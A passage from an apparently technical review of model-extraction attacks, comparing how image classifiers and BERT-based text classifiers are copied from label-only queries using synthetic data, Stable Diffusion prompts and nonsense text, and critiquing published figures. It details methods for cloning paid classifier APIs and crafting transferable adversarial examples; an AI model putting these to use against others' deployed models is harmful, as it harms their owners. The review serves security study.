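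Yang, Yin and colleagues also got worse results from DFTA than its original paper reported. Their adversarial examples fooled a CIFAR-10 victim 52.90% of the time after 8 million queries. Zhang, Li and colleagues had reported 99.41% after 250,000 queries, using the same standard method (projected gradient descent) to make the examples. The clone's design may account for part of the difference. Zhang, Li and colleagues copied a ResNet-34 with a ResNet-18, a network from the same family, whereas Yang, Yin and colleagues used a pair of clones from other families. But the design cannot be the whole explanation, because adversarial examples made with DisGUIDE and that same pair fooled the same victim 99.60% of the time.

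Two separate teams therefore failed to get close to DFTA's published results. These papers include no comparable check of QEDG, and its 43.86% is self-reported.

Even that figure is for a copy that gets more than half of the test pictures wrong. Copying is harder still on datasets with more classes. IDEAL used 2 million queries on CIFAR-100, and its best clone reached 36.96% accuracy, compared with the victim's 89.45%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the clone reached 27.95% and the victim 64.53%.

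### What the "consistency" figures measure

Pei and colleagues also report a "consistency rate" for each clone. The numbers fit Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, rather than the raw agreement that the name suggests. For DaST on CIFAR-10, the paper gives an accuracy of 11.92% and a consistency rate of 2.18%.

The CIFAR-10 test set has the same number of pictures in each class. If the victim also returns its ten labels about equally often, a clone that answers independently of it will agree with it on about 10% of pictures, whatever the distribution of the clone's answers. Raw agreement of 2.18% would be far worse than guessing. It would also be impossible for any victim with an accuracy above 90.3%, because agreement can't be lower than the sum of the two models' accuracies minus 100%.

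Read as kappa, 2.18% makes sense. With a chance agreement of 0.1, the observed agreement is

p_o = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0218 = 0.12

or 12%, almost the same as the clone's accuracy.

The paper's explanation of the formula swaps the names of observed and chance agreement. The formula as explained would give DaST a score of about −2.2%. The published score is positive, so the mistake appears to be only in the explanation, not in the calculation.

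Reading these kappa figures as raw agreement underestimates the clones. On ten balanced classes, a kappa of 0.40 corresponds to 46% agreement and a kappa of 0.90 to 91%, so the gap is largest for poor clones. With a hundred balanced classes, it is less than one percentage point. Other papers' agreement rates can also be converted to kappa. Pal and colleagues' clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier agreed with its victim on 63.75% of pictures after 10,000 random photographs, which is a kappa of about 0.60.

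### The missing comparison with DFMS-HL

Pei and colleagues cite DFMS-HL but do not test it. The published version would exceed their query budget, because its two initial clones alone take 100,000 queries.

When Sanyal and colleagues started from greyscale drawings, their first clone reached 44.57% accuracy after 50,000 queries. That is about the same as QEDG's 43.86% after 30,000, and better than either DFTA or IDEAL in Pei and colleagues' runs with 50,000. The victims may have differed in how easy they were to copy, so these results don't establish which attack is best. But simple drawings and an ordinary GAN may do nearly as well when queries are limited as a generator trained specifically to produce good queries.

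An attacker who can use photographs has less reason to choose any of these attacks. Pal and colleagues trained a clone from scratch on labels for 10,000 photographs, and it agreed with its victim far more often than a clone with QEDG's 43.86% accuracy could agree with a highly accurate victim. If the victim were right on 94% of pictures, for example, the two could agree on at most about 50%.

### Inaccurate clones still fool the victim

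Small query budgets look much more dangerous when the clone is used to make adversarial examples. DFTA's clone of the CIFAR-10 classifier was 61.9% accurate after 60,000 queries, and its adversarial examples fooled the victim 98.0% of the time. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted only pictures that the victim had classified correctly, and changed each colour value by at most 8/255 of its range. DFME used a much larger budget and produced a clone that was only 43.9% accurate, about the same as QEDG's, but the DFME clone's adversarial examples succeeded 97.8% of the time.

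These rates are for *untargeted* attacks, in which any wrong label counts as success. In a *targeted* attack, the victim has to return a particular wrong label. This requires the clone to have learned where that class lies, and DFTA's clones were less useful for it:

| Victim | Queries | Any wrong label | A chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20,000 | 95.90% | 28.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250,000 | 99.22% | 76.95% |
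| CIFAR-100 | 250,000 | 91.31% | 46.88% |

The victims returned only labels. The researchers made these examples with the basic iterative method and allowed a larger change for the digits, 32/255.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also attacked the digit classifier from Microsoft Azure's tutorial, the kind of model DaST had attacked with millions of queries. After 9,200 label-only queries (92 cents at $0.0001 each), their adversarial examples fooled it every time. The clone was 89.11% accurate, compared with 91.80% for the victim. The researchers describe the Azure model as too simple to test their method well.

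IDEAL's result on Azure is more puzzling. Zhang, Chen and Lyu say they followed DaST's set-up and reached over 98% test accuracy after 10,000 queries. If they attacked the same tutorial model, their clone was about six points more accurate than the classifier that supplied all its labels. A clone can correct a few of its victim's errors, but an improvement this large from synthetic digits is unlikely, so they may have attacked a better classifier.

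## Queries made by pre-trained image generators

A text-to-image diffusion model turns a written description, or *prompt*, into a picture. Its developers add random noise to a very large collection of captioned pictures and train a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the prompt guiding each step. Stable Diffusion, the model used in the attacks below, does this in a compressed space. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, but the model works on a 4 × 64 × 64 array of 16,384 numbers, called the *latent*, which a decoder turns into a picture.

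An attacker who uses a pre-trained image generator doesn't have to train one. DFMS-HL sent the victim 8 million pictures while training its generator and clone together, whereas Stable Diffusion can produce a realistic picture of a cat for the first query. The attacker instead has to find prompts that produce pictures like those the victim was built to classify.

### Prompts made from class names

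The simplest prompt names a class, as in "an image of a cat". Hondru and Ionescu (2023), in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*, claim to be the first to use diffusion models to make queries for model stealing. In their attack, ASPKD, the attacker generates many pictures from such prompts but sends only some to the victim. To choose them, the attacker groups the pictures by class, using the values in one of the clone's hidden layers, and draws from each group with probabilities that depend on a picture's distance from the group's centre. The attacker gives every remaining picture a *pseudo-label*, copied from the labelled pictures nearest to it in the same hidden layer, and then trains the clone on both sets.

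In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) query the victim in a single round. They generate 200,000 pictures for each data set from prompts such as "a photo of a church" and train a clone on them, using the class names in the prompts as labels. They then send the victim a small selection of the pictures, spread evenly over the classes, and continue training the clone on the labels the victim returns. The table gives clone accuracy for ResNet-34 victims.

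| Data set | Victim's accuracy | Queries | DFMS-HL | DisGUIDE | Single round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.92% | 5,000 | 11.17% | 12.57% | 81.51% |
| Imagenette | 92.26% | 1,000 | 10.82% | 11.31% | 69.97% |
| ImageSquawk, another ImageNet subset | 92.47% | 30 | 10.71% | 11.53% | 73.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.89% | 150,000 | 1.12% | 1.27% | 60.51% |
| TinyImageNet | 64.55% | 200,000 | 0.55% | 0.65% | 45.97% |

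DFMS-HL and DisGUIDE did little better than guessing, but both need millions of queries to work well. Shi and colleagues also gave the earlier attacks 100 times as many queries, and on CIFAR-10 the best of them was still 32.3 points behind. However, the DisGUIDE paper reported 87.93% with 8 million queries.

Most of the single-round clone's accuracy comes from the generator. On CIFAR-10, the clone was 80.6% accurate before the first query, and the victim's 5,000 labels added only about one point. On ImageSquawk, 30 labels for ten classes carry at most 100 bits, far too little to explain an accuracy of 73.64%. When Shi and colleagues skipped the first training stage on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 47.9%. The lower figure is a better measure of what an attacker can learn from 5,000 labels on the generated pictures. The victim's labels added more on CIFAR-100, where the clone started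 at 45.5% and gained 15 points.

Shafran and colleagues argue that the attacker's own data may explain most of an attack's success, and this criticism applies especially well to pre-trained image generators. Anyone with Stable Diffusion and a list of ten class names could train the 80.6% classifier without querying a victim model. The low query count is therefore weak evidence that labels leak much about a CIFAR-10 classifier.

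Extra queries seem to improve the clone's adversarial examples more than its accuracy. As the budget rose from 10,000 to 200,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 clone's accuracy rose only from 84.22% to 87.8%, but the share of its adversarial examples that fooled the victim rose from 68.79% to 99.32%. The exact fooling rates are uncertain, because the main results give only 70.79% for the same kind of attack at 150,000 queries.

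### Stealix: evolving a prompt from labels

Class names make poor prompts when they don't describe how the pictures look. EuroSAT, a collection of satellite pictures, has classes such as "River" and "Residential", and prompts with only those words tend to produce ordinary photographs instead of views from above. Zhuang and colleagues therefore designed Stealix for an attacker who has no class names and no skill at writing prompts. The attacker has one real picture of each class and gets only top-1 labels from the victim model.

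For each class c, the attack repeats four steps:

1. Form ten groups of pictures. A full group has the real picture, a generated picture that the victim labelled c, and a generated picture that it labelled as something else. In the first round each group has only the real picture.
2. Find a prompt for each group that matches the first two pictures but not the third.
3. Generate ten pictures from each prompt, send them to the victim, and score the prompt by how many the victim labels c.
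4. Build ten new groups from those with the best scores and return to step 2.

Step 2 uses OpenCLIP, a public model that converts both pictures and texts into vectors. A picture and a fitting description get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between them is high. If I(x) is the vector for picture x and T(p) the vector for prompt p, the loss for each picture is

1 − cos(I(x), T(p)) if the victim labelled x as c, and max(0, cos(I(x), T(p))) otherwise

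and the attacker minimises the sum over the group. This is a *contrastive* loss, because it pulls the prompt towards some pictures and pushes it away from others. Suppose a prompt has cosines of 0.30 with the real picture, 0.35 with the generated picture from the right class and 0.25 with the one from a wrong class. The loss is 0.70 + 0.65 + 0.25 = 1.60. If another prompt has cosines of 0.28, 0.34 and 0.05, it matches the right pictures slightly less well, but its loss is lower, at 1.43, because it no longer describes the wrong one.

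A prompt consists of 16 tokens (words or pieces of words). Gradient descent takes small steps and can't jump between words, so the attack adjusts 16 continuous vectors instead. At each of 500 steps, it finds the vocabulary entries nearest to these vectors, computes the gradient at those entries, and uses it to update the continuous vectors. This takes about 18 seconds per prompt on EuroSAT and requires no further queries, since the victim has already labelled the generated pictures.

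In one example, the real picture for the class "person" also showed a large dog. The first prompt included "beagle" and "collie", Stable Diffusion generated pictures of dogs, and the victim labelled none of them "person". The next prompt, made with a dog picture as the negative example, included "hands" instead of the breeds, and the victim labelled every picture "person". The rest of each prompt was nearly meaningless.

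The score in step 3 is the *prompt consistency*:

PC = (number of the M pictures that the victim labels c) / M

with M = 10. The score needs only labels, so hiding the probabilities doesn't interfere with the search. It is a rough measure, though. A prompt that succeeds 70% of the time in the long run will score anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9 in about nine trials out of ten.

Step 4 is a *genetic algorithm*, a search that recombines the best candidates and makes random changes. The highest-scoring group passes into the next round. To choose each parent of the other groups, the attacker draws five groups at random and keeps the best. Two parents then exchange pictures to form a new group, and each picture has a 60% chance of being swapped for a random one from the attacker's stock. Each prompt uses ten queries, so a budget of 500 queries per class allows 50 prompts, or five rounds. At the end,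 the attacker trains the clone on all the generated pictures with the victim's labels, including those that missed the intended class.

### Results with 500 queries per class

Zhuang and colleagues tested Stealix on four victims, including one trained on PASCAL VOC and one on DomainNet. PASCAL VOC contains photographs with several objects, and the largest object determines the class. DomainNet mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and other styles. They compared Stealix with other methods, including Real Guidance, which uses the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and DA-Fusion, which fits its prompt to the real picture without using the victim's labels. Every method had 500 queries per class except DFME, which had 2 million.

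| Clone | EuroSAT | PASCAL VOC | CIFAR-10 | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim, for comparison | 98.2% | 82.7% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| Victim's own training pictures | 95.6% | 34.6% | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Knockoff Nets | 40.1% | 22.3% | 24.4% | 39.3% |
| DFME | 11.1% | 6.6% | 23.7% | 18.5% |
| ASPKD | 39.2% | 25.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| Real Guidance | 51.2% | 24.0% | 27.4% | 31.9% |
| DA-Fusion | 59.0% | 16.4% | 26.7% | 28.4% |
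| Stealix | 65.9% | 40.0% | 49.6% | 48.4% |

Stealix's claimed gain of "up to 22.2%" is its lead in percentage points over Real Guidance on CIFAR-10. Its lead over the second-best method was 6.9 points on EuroSAT, 14.3 on PASCAL VOC and 9.1 on DomainNet. With ten classes, the attack takes 5,000 queries, which cost 50 cents in total at $0.0001 each. On PASCAL VOC, Stealix even did better than an attacker who had the victim's own training images, because there are only about 73 of those per class.

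ASPKD's pseudo-labels did not help in this comparison. ASPKD used the same kind of pictures as Real Guidance, with 5,000 per class instead of 500, but its clone was clearly better only on PASCAL VOC and was 12 points worse on EuroSAT. One likely reason is that an inaccurate clone gives many pictures the wrong pseudo-label.

The table makes the older attacks look weaker than they are. The Knockoff Nets attacker sent satellite pictures to CIFAR-10 classifiers and CIFAR-10 pictures to the other victims, and both collections are narrow. Pal and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier much more closely using random ImageNet photographs, although their victim was a different network and they used twice as many queries.

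In Zhuang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, DFME reached 87.4% accuracy when it received the probability vectors it was designed for. Accuracy fell to 76.4% when they rounded the pictures to the 256 colour levels of an ordinary image file. DFME's probes typically change a colour value by about 1/400 of one level, so rounding removes most of the change. Accuracy fell to 23.7% when the classifier also returned only labels. The comparison does not include DFMS-HL or DisGUIDE, which make much better label-only clones but need more than a thousand times as many queries as Stealix.

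Compared with a version that fits prompts to the real picture alone, the prompt search added less than six points of accuracy on EuroSAT and almost 16 on CIFAR-10. The version without the search reached 60.1% on EuroSAT, slightly better than DA-Fusion. To simulate a human attacker, Zhuang and colleagues also had InstructBLIP, a model that describes pictures, write prompts from the real EuroSAT picture and the class name. The victim assigned only 8.8% of the pictures made from "an aerial view of a residential area" to the residential class, compared with 71.0% of those made from Stealix's prompt. The clone trained with InstructBLIP's prompts was 55.2% accurate.

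### What the consistency score measures

Prompt consistency is meant to indicate whether generated pictures resemble the victim's training data. Zhuang and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between the average features of generated and real pictures in the victim's last hidden layer. Prompts with higher consistency had smaller distances, with rank correlations between −0.63 and −0.88. Clones trained on pictures from these prompts were also more accurate when the number of correctly labelled pictures was the same.

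High prompt consistency alone doesn't guarantee an accurate clone. On CIFAR-10, Real Guidance's prompts were about as consistent as Stealix's, but its clone was 22 points less accurate. The difference seems to come from the variety of the generated pictures. On a measure of how much of the real data they cover, Stealix scored 0.76 and Real Guidance 0.40.

If a prompt's consistency is close to 100%, the victim's labels are predictable and reveal little about the victim, but the pictures still help train a clone that cannot yet recognise frogs. It is therefore hard to tell how much Stealix gets from the victim and how much from Stable Diffusion.

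When the clone trained on the intended classes of DA-Fusion's pictures instead of the victim's labels, its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 29.9% on EuroSAT and from 26.7% to 18.9% on CIFAR-10. The victim's labels helped partly because many pictures didn't show their intended class. On EuroSAT, for instance, DA-Fusion often produced blocks of random colour. The same test on Stealix's CIFAR-10 pictures would probably show a smaller difference, since the victim nearly always gave them the intended label.

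Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a public classifier of unsafe-for-work pictures whose training data is private. On a test set of 200 pictures, divided equally between two classes, the clone reached 73.0% accuracy after 1,000 queries, compared with 92.0% for the victim. They describe this as "effectively replicating" the victim, which overstates the result, since guessing would score 50%. Real Guidance scored 50.0% because it produced no unsafe pictures.

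### DiMEx and the missing entropy

DiMEx, Thesia and Suthar's attack from January 2026, searches the latents of Stable Diffusion directly. Trying out points in a space of 16,384 dimensions would take too many queries, so the attacker searches a much smaller space of vectors θ and converts each one into a latent with a fixed random matrix A. One round works as follows:

1. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of untried points along with its uncertainty, selects the next θ.
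2. The attacker computes the latent z = Aθ and makes several slightly altered copies of it.
3. Stable Diffusion turns the copies into pictures, and the attacker sends them to the victim and stores the answers for training the clone.
4. The attacker computes the entropy of the victim's output for the picture from z and gives this value to the Gaussian process.

The search looks for pictures with high entropy, which probably lie near the victim's decision boundary.

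A one-hot label has zero entropy for every picture. A Gaussian process that receives only zeros cannot separate good regions of the latent space from bad ones, so the search has no guidance. Yet the experiments assume a victim that returns only the top-1 label, and the main result, 52.1% agreement on SVHN house numbers after 2,000 queries, comes from the hard-label column of the results.

Thesia and Suthar do not resolve this contradiction. Their threat model allows either labels or probabilities, but the paper's only search objective and only algorithm both use the entropy of the victim's output. An attacker who saw only labels could adapt the method in two ways that the paper does not describe. They could use the clone's entropy instead of the victim's, or they could compute the entropy of the label counts in each batch of similar pictures. If the victim labelled five of ten pictures "3"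 and the other five "8", that entropy would be 0.69.

If the search ran on zeros, the 52.1% reflects the value of Stable Diffusion's pictures, not the search. If it used probabilities, the result does not belong in a label-only comparison. Thesia and Suthar do not report a run with randomly chosen latents, which would have helped settle the matter. They also don't say what prompt they used, if any, although a prompt would strongly affect whether Stable Diffusion draws digits.

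These are the label-only results, as agreement with the victim:

| Data set | Attack | 2,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Knockoff Nets | 45.2% | 68.4% | 91.2% |
| | DFME | 35.6% | 75.2% | 94.1% |
| | DiMEx | 52.1% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Knockoff Nets | 35.4% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| | DFME | 25.1% | 62.3% | 85.2% |
| | DiMEx | 41.5% | 68.9% | 83.1% |
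| CIFAR-100 | Knockoff Nets | 15.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| | DFME | 5.0% | 18.0% | 40.0% |
| | DiMEx | 20.0% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

DiMEx's advertised lead of more than 16 points on SVHN is measured against DFME. Knockoff Nets, which sent public photographs as queries, came within seven points of DiMEx. By 100,000 queries, DFME had overtaken DiMEx on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

DFME's figures are hard to believe. If the CIFAR-10 victim was 95% accurate, an agreement of 85.2% means the clone was at least 80% accurate. Zhang, Chen and Lyu's label-only DFME clone was less than half as accurate after 250,000 queries, and Zhuang and colleagues' was even less accurate after 20 million. Starting the clone from ImageNet weights might explain part of the gap, but the paper mentions such weights only for the victims. Until another team reproduces these results, the 52.1% is weak evidence of how well a classifier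 can be copied from labels alone.

### Whether a borrowed generator counts as data-free

Wang and Luan apply the term "data-free" to an attack that uses Stable Diffusion, and Thesia and Suthar apply it to DiMEx. The single-round attack is also data-free in this sense, but Stealix, strictly speaking, is not, because it starts with one real picture per class.

For everyday objects, Stable Diffusion contains something very like the victim's data. Its training data includes many pictures of cats, ships and trucks, and the single-round clone's 80.6% accuracy before any query shows how much of CIFAR-10 an attacker can get from it. Sanyal and colleagues' drawings of triangles and ellipses provide nothing comparable, so the results of the two kinds of attack measure different things, even though both papers use the term "data-free".

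The distinction matters little to a model's owner, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion. It matters when researchers use a clone's accuracy to judge how much information leaked from the victim model. The right baseline is a clone trained on the same generated images without any queries, which Shi and colleagues are unusual in reporting.

### Pictures the generator cannot make

A pre-trained generator helps much less when its training data contained few images like those the victim classifies. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on tissue samples, classified as benign or tumour, and on photographs of retinas with five grades of diabetic eye disease. The budget was again 500 queries per class, or 2 million for DFME.

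| Clone | Tissue samples | Retinas |
|---|---|---|
| Victim, for comparison | 91.2% | 61.7% |
| Victim's own training pictures | 76.3% | 59.4% |
| Knockoff Nets with CIFAR-10 pictures | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| DFME | 50.0% | 46.1% |
| Real Guidance | 61.8% | 56.1% |
| Stealix | 62.2% | 58.0% |

On tissue samples, Stealix was 12 points better than the two attacks that learned nothing, but only 0.4 points better than a prompt containing the class name. On retina images, the clone reached 94% of the victim's accuracy, but querying with CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles worked almost as well, so most of that accuracy did not depend on realistic retinas. Zhuang and colleagues note that Stable Diffusion struggled to generate retina images.

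Prompt consistency is also less reliable in such cases. A tissue classifier labels every picture benign or tumour, even a picture of a carpet, so a prompt can have perfect consistency and still produce pictures that look nothing like tissue. If no prompt produces pictures of the right class, every score is zero and the genetic search has no better candidates to select.

Satellite pictures fall between these cases. Stealix found prompts that produced views from above, and its EuroSAT clone reached 65.9%. Using the victim's own training pictures gave 95.6% with no more queries, so the gap of almost 30 points is due to the pictures alone.

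This reduces the threat to the classifiers most worth stealing. Hondru and Ionescu point out that open models for popular data sets such as CIFAR-10 are easy to obtain, and that customers pay for access when they need other classes. These are often specialised, and Stable Diffusion may have seen few examples of them. Industrial inspection is one such case, but none of these four papers tests a classifier of manufactured parts. Stealix and DiMEx used versions of Stable Diffusion from 2022, and a newer generator, or one trained on medical or industrial pictures, could do better on such classes.

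## Copying text classifiers

Text classifiers assign writing to classes, such as positive or negative for film reviews, or topics for news articles. An attacker can copy one in much the same way as an image classifier, by sending it sentences and training a clone on the labels it returns. But most methods for making good image queries do not work for text.

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly and still have a valid picture, but can't change words in the same way. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and the attacker can compute how the clone's output would change if those numbers moved. But the victim accepts only words, and hardly any point near a word's embedding belongs to another word. If "good" lies at (0.90, 0.20) and its nearest neighbour, "fine", at (0.70, 0.10), a small step from "good" to (0.89, 0.20) matches no word the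 attacker could send. The attacker has to swap whole words, and one swap can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Attacks such as DisGUIDE have a similar problem with text, because they train the generator by passing gradients through its pictures, and ordinary gradients can't pass through a choice between words. *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019) tried to find informative queries with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word swaps, but had limited success.

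The attacker also has an advantage with text, because many classifiers start from a public language model that the attacker can download too. One such model is BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words in a large amount of ordinary writing. The owner adds a small final layer and *fine-tunes* the whole network, which means training it a little further on labelled examples. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, and a final layer for two classes adds only about 2,000.

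### Random words and Wikipedia sentences

Krishna and colleagues copied BERT-large classifiers for three tasks without using any of the classifiers' training data. In SST-2, the classifier decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In BoolQ, it answers a yes-or-no question about a passage.

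They used two kinds of query. For a nonsense query, they picked a random Wikipedia sentence and drew the same number of words at random from the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles. For a Wikipedia query, they took a real sentence and replaced any word outside those 10,000 with a random one from the list.

MNLI and BoolQ needed an extra rule because the two parts of each input have to be related. For MNLI, the second sentence was a copy of the first with three words replaced at random. For BoolQ, the question was a word such as "is" or "does" followed by a string of words from the passage.

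The table gives each clone's accuracy and its agreement with the victim. Only the clones trained on Wikipedia text show what an attacker can do with labels alone, because the victim returned probabilities for the nonsense text.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Victim's accuracy | Wikipedia text, labels only | Nonsense, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews | 67,349 | $62.35 | 93.1% | 91.3% / 94.2% | 90.1% / 92.8% |
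| MNLI, sentence pairs | 392,702 | $387.82 | 85.8% | 77.1% / 80.9% | 76.3% / 80.4% |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 9,427 | $5.42 | 76.1% | 66.0% / 73.0% | training failed |

The number of queries equals the size of each victim's training set. The costs are based on Google's prices for text analysis and are consistent with a charge of about $1 per thousand queries after the first 5,000, which are free. That is ten times Amazon's old price of $0.10 per thousand predictions.

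The SST-2 sentiment clone is almost as accurate as its victim, but the BoolQ clone learned little. Its accuracy is only four points above the 62.1% it would get by always giving the more common answer. Even with the victim's probabilities and 50 times as many queries, at a cost of $516, its accuracy reached only 72.7%. If the classes are about equally common, the label-only clones' agreement with their victims corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on SST-2 and 0.71 on MNLI.

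Nonsense queries are less efficient than Wikipedia text when the attacker has few queries. With access to probabilities and a tenth of the SST-2 query budget, the attacker got 89.6% accuracy from Wikipedia text and 75.9% from nonsense. Accuracy levelled off by the full budget for both kinds of query, and ten times as many queries brought no further gain. Krishna and colleagues did not report results for nonsense queries with labels alone. These would probably work for sentiment too, since hiding the probabilities lowered the Wikipedia clones' scores by less than a point on every task.

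### Which nonsense works best

Krishna and colleagues also compared ways of making MNLI queries, again with probabilities. The first sentence of each query is a string of random words from MNLI's vocabulary in the first column of results, and an unaltered Wikipedia sentence in the second. The figures are clone accuracy, and guessing would score about 33%.

| Second sentence | First sentence is random words | First sentence is from Wikipedia |
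|---|---|---|
| Made independently | 54.64% | 52.03% |
| First sentence, shuffled | 66.56% | 56.11% |
| One word replaced | 76.69% | 72.81% |
| Two words replaced | 76.95% | 74.58% |
| Three words replaced | 78.13% | 76.03% |
| Four words replaced | 77.74% | 76.53% |

Two independent sentences have few words in common, so the victim almost always labels the pair "neutral" or "contradiction". When the second sentence is a shuffled copy of the first, the label is usually "entailment". Replacing a few words produces a more even mix of all three labels. As with images, this balance would probably matter even more when the victim returns only labels.

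Grammar made much less difference. With three words replaced, real Wikipedia sentences were only about 1.5 points better than random words from the same vocabulary. Limiting the vocabulary to common words helped about as much. Choosing the right overlap between the two sentences added about 24 points. The best nonsense queries scored 78.13%, slightly above the best Wikipedia queries at 77.80%, although an attacker without the victim's data would not know which words MNLI contains.

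### Why nonsense can teach sentiment

Suppose a simple sentiment classifier gives each word a score, adds the scores and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. If "terrible" scores −3 and most other words score close to zero, most strings that contain "terrible" will be labelled negative. The attacker can't tell from a single label which word was responsible. But over many strings, "terrible" appears with negative labels much more often than with positive ones, and a clone trained on these strings and their labels learns this difference. The attacker can recover the weights of a linear classifier from random labelled points in much the same way.

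By a rough calculation, the SST-2 budget is large enough for this. If the strings average 20 words, each of the 10,000 words appears in about 135 of the 67,349 queries. A word with no effect on a balanced classifier would then get positive labels 50% of the time, with a standard error of about four percentage points, so a word that raised this share to 65% would stand out. With a tenth of the queries, each word appears only about 13 times and the standard error is 14 points, so the same word would be hard to tell from one with no effect.

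BERT does more than add up word scores, but its predictions on nonsense text still depend on the words. In the experiment, the victim model gave "Treasury constant instance border. v inspiration" an 85% probability of being positive, perhaps because of the word "inspiration". Random images lack such cues because a single pixel means nothing by itself.

Pre-training gives the clone much of the knowledge that it can't get from the nonsense strings. BERT has already learned that "terrible" and "dreadful" occur in similar contexts, so the clone can apply what it learns about one word to the other without another query. Most of the clone's knowledge of word order must also come from pre-training. The chance that "good" directly follows "not" anywhere in the 67,349 strings is about one in 80, so the clone learns almost nothing about that phrase from the victim's answers.

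### What the pre-trained model contributes

A better pre-trained model makes a better clone, even when the victim started from a weaker one. BERT-base is a smaller version with 12 layers. Krishna and colleagues tried all four combinations on MNLI, with Wikipedia queries and probabilities:

| Victim started from | Clone started from | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 77.8% |
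| BERT-base | BERT-large | 76.3% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 75.7% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 72.5% |

Their test without a pre-trained language model used question answering instead of classification, but it is the most direct evidence of how much pre-training helps. They trained a network called QANet on a BERT victim's answers and measured how closely its own answers overlapped with the correct ones. QANet scored 79.5 out of 100 when the queries were real questions, so it could learn the task, but it scored only 58.9 with Wikipedia queries and 55.9 with nonsense. A clone that started from BERT-large scored 90.6, 86.1 and 79.1 with the same three kinds of query. Pre-training therefore added about 27 points with Wikipedia queries and 23 with nonsense, but only about 11 with real questions.

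In *The Thieves on Sesame Street are Polyglots*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2020) sent gibberish to a victim built for one language and used its answers to teach the task to a clone that started from a multilingual model. The clone handled several other languages far better than the victim did, even though it had never seen a well-formed input for the task. Its knowledge of those languages must have come from pre-training.

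A more accurate clone can agree with the victim less often. *MeaeQ* (2023) presents an attack that selects text related to the victim's task. In its tests, clones that started from RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, were more accurate than clones that started from BERT but agreed with the victim less often. MeaeQ needed about half as many queries as the methods it was compared with. At the smaller of two query budgets, its clones reached up to 92.8% of the victim's accuracy on SST-2 and 88.8% on hate speech.

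### Marich: choosing which texts to send

An attacker with a large collection of public text can use the clone to decide which texts are worth a query, as Pal and colleagues did with photographs. Karmakar and Basu (2023), in *Marich*, apply three filters in turn, and their attack needs only labels. The attacker first trains a clone on the victim's labels for a random batch of texts, then repeats these steps:

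1. Run the clone on every unused text and keep those with the highest entropy, on which the clone is most uncertain.
2. For each of these, compute how the entropy would change with small changes to the input. Group the resulting gradients into as many clusters as there are classes and use the cluster centres to choose a varied subset.
3. Among the texts that the victim has already labelled, find those on which the clone does worst. Of the remaining candidates, keep those most similar to these.
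4. Send the candidates that are left to the victim and train the clone on all the answers so far.

The attacker would like to send texts on which the clone and victim disagree, but cannot know the victim's label before sending a text. In the third step, the attacker therefore uses texts similar to those the clone has already got wrong, as the next best option.

The published formula for the second step selects the gradients with the smallest total squared distance to all the centres, which is not what Karmakar and Basu intend. These gradients are the ones closest to the centres' average. Suppose the gradients are single numbers and the two centres are −1 and 1. A text whose gradient is −1, in the middle of one cluster, has a total of 0 + 4 = 4. A text whose gradient is 0, between the clusters, has a total of 1 + 1 = 2, so the formula ranks it higher. The effect is limited because this step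 keeps 80% of the candidates, but it removes the most unusual ones instead of making the batch more varied.

Karmakar and Basu compared Marich with five simpler rules, including random selection, using the same number of queries for each. The victims returned only labels. The table gives the clones' accuracy, with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Victim and its accuracy | Source of queries | Queries | Clone | Marich | Best other rule |
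|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news topics, 98.65% | AG News articles | 474 | BERT | 85.45% ± 5.96 | 79.25% ± 12.67 |
| MNIST digits, 90.82% | Handwritten letters | 1,863 | Logistic regression | 73.98% ± 5.96 | 52.60% ± 3.55 |
| MNIST digits, 90.82% | CIFAR-10 pictures | 959 | Logistic regression | 81.06% ± 0.56 | 79.09% ± 1.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 91.82% | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | Small CNN | 56.11% ± 1.34 | 42.05% ± 1.38 |
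| CIFAR-10, 91.82% | ImageNet photographs | 8,429 | Pre-trained ResNet-18 | 71.65% ± 0.88 | 70.67% ± 0.12 |

The last two rows have the same victim and number of queries. Marich beat the next best rule by 14 points with the small network, but by only one point with a pre-trained clone. Every rule did better with the pre-trained clone than Marich did with the small network, so choosing good starting weights mattered more than choosing good queries.

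On news articles, Marich's lead is six points, but accuracy varied so much between runs that ten runs are not enough to rule out chance. Another table in the paper gives different figures for this result: 1,070 queries and 87.01% accuracy. The claim that the clones reach up to 95% of the victim's accuracy depends on a figure of 86.83% for the digit classifier queried with CIFAR-10 pictures, but the paper's tables give 81.06%.

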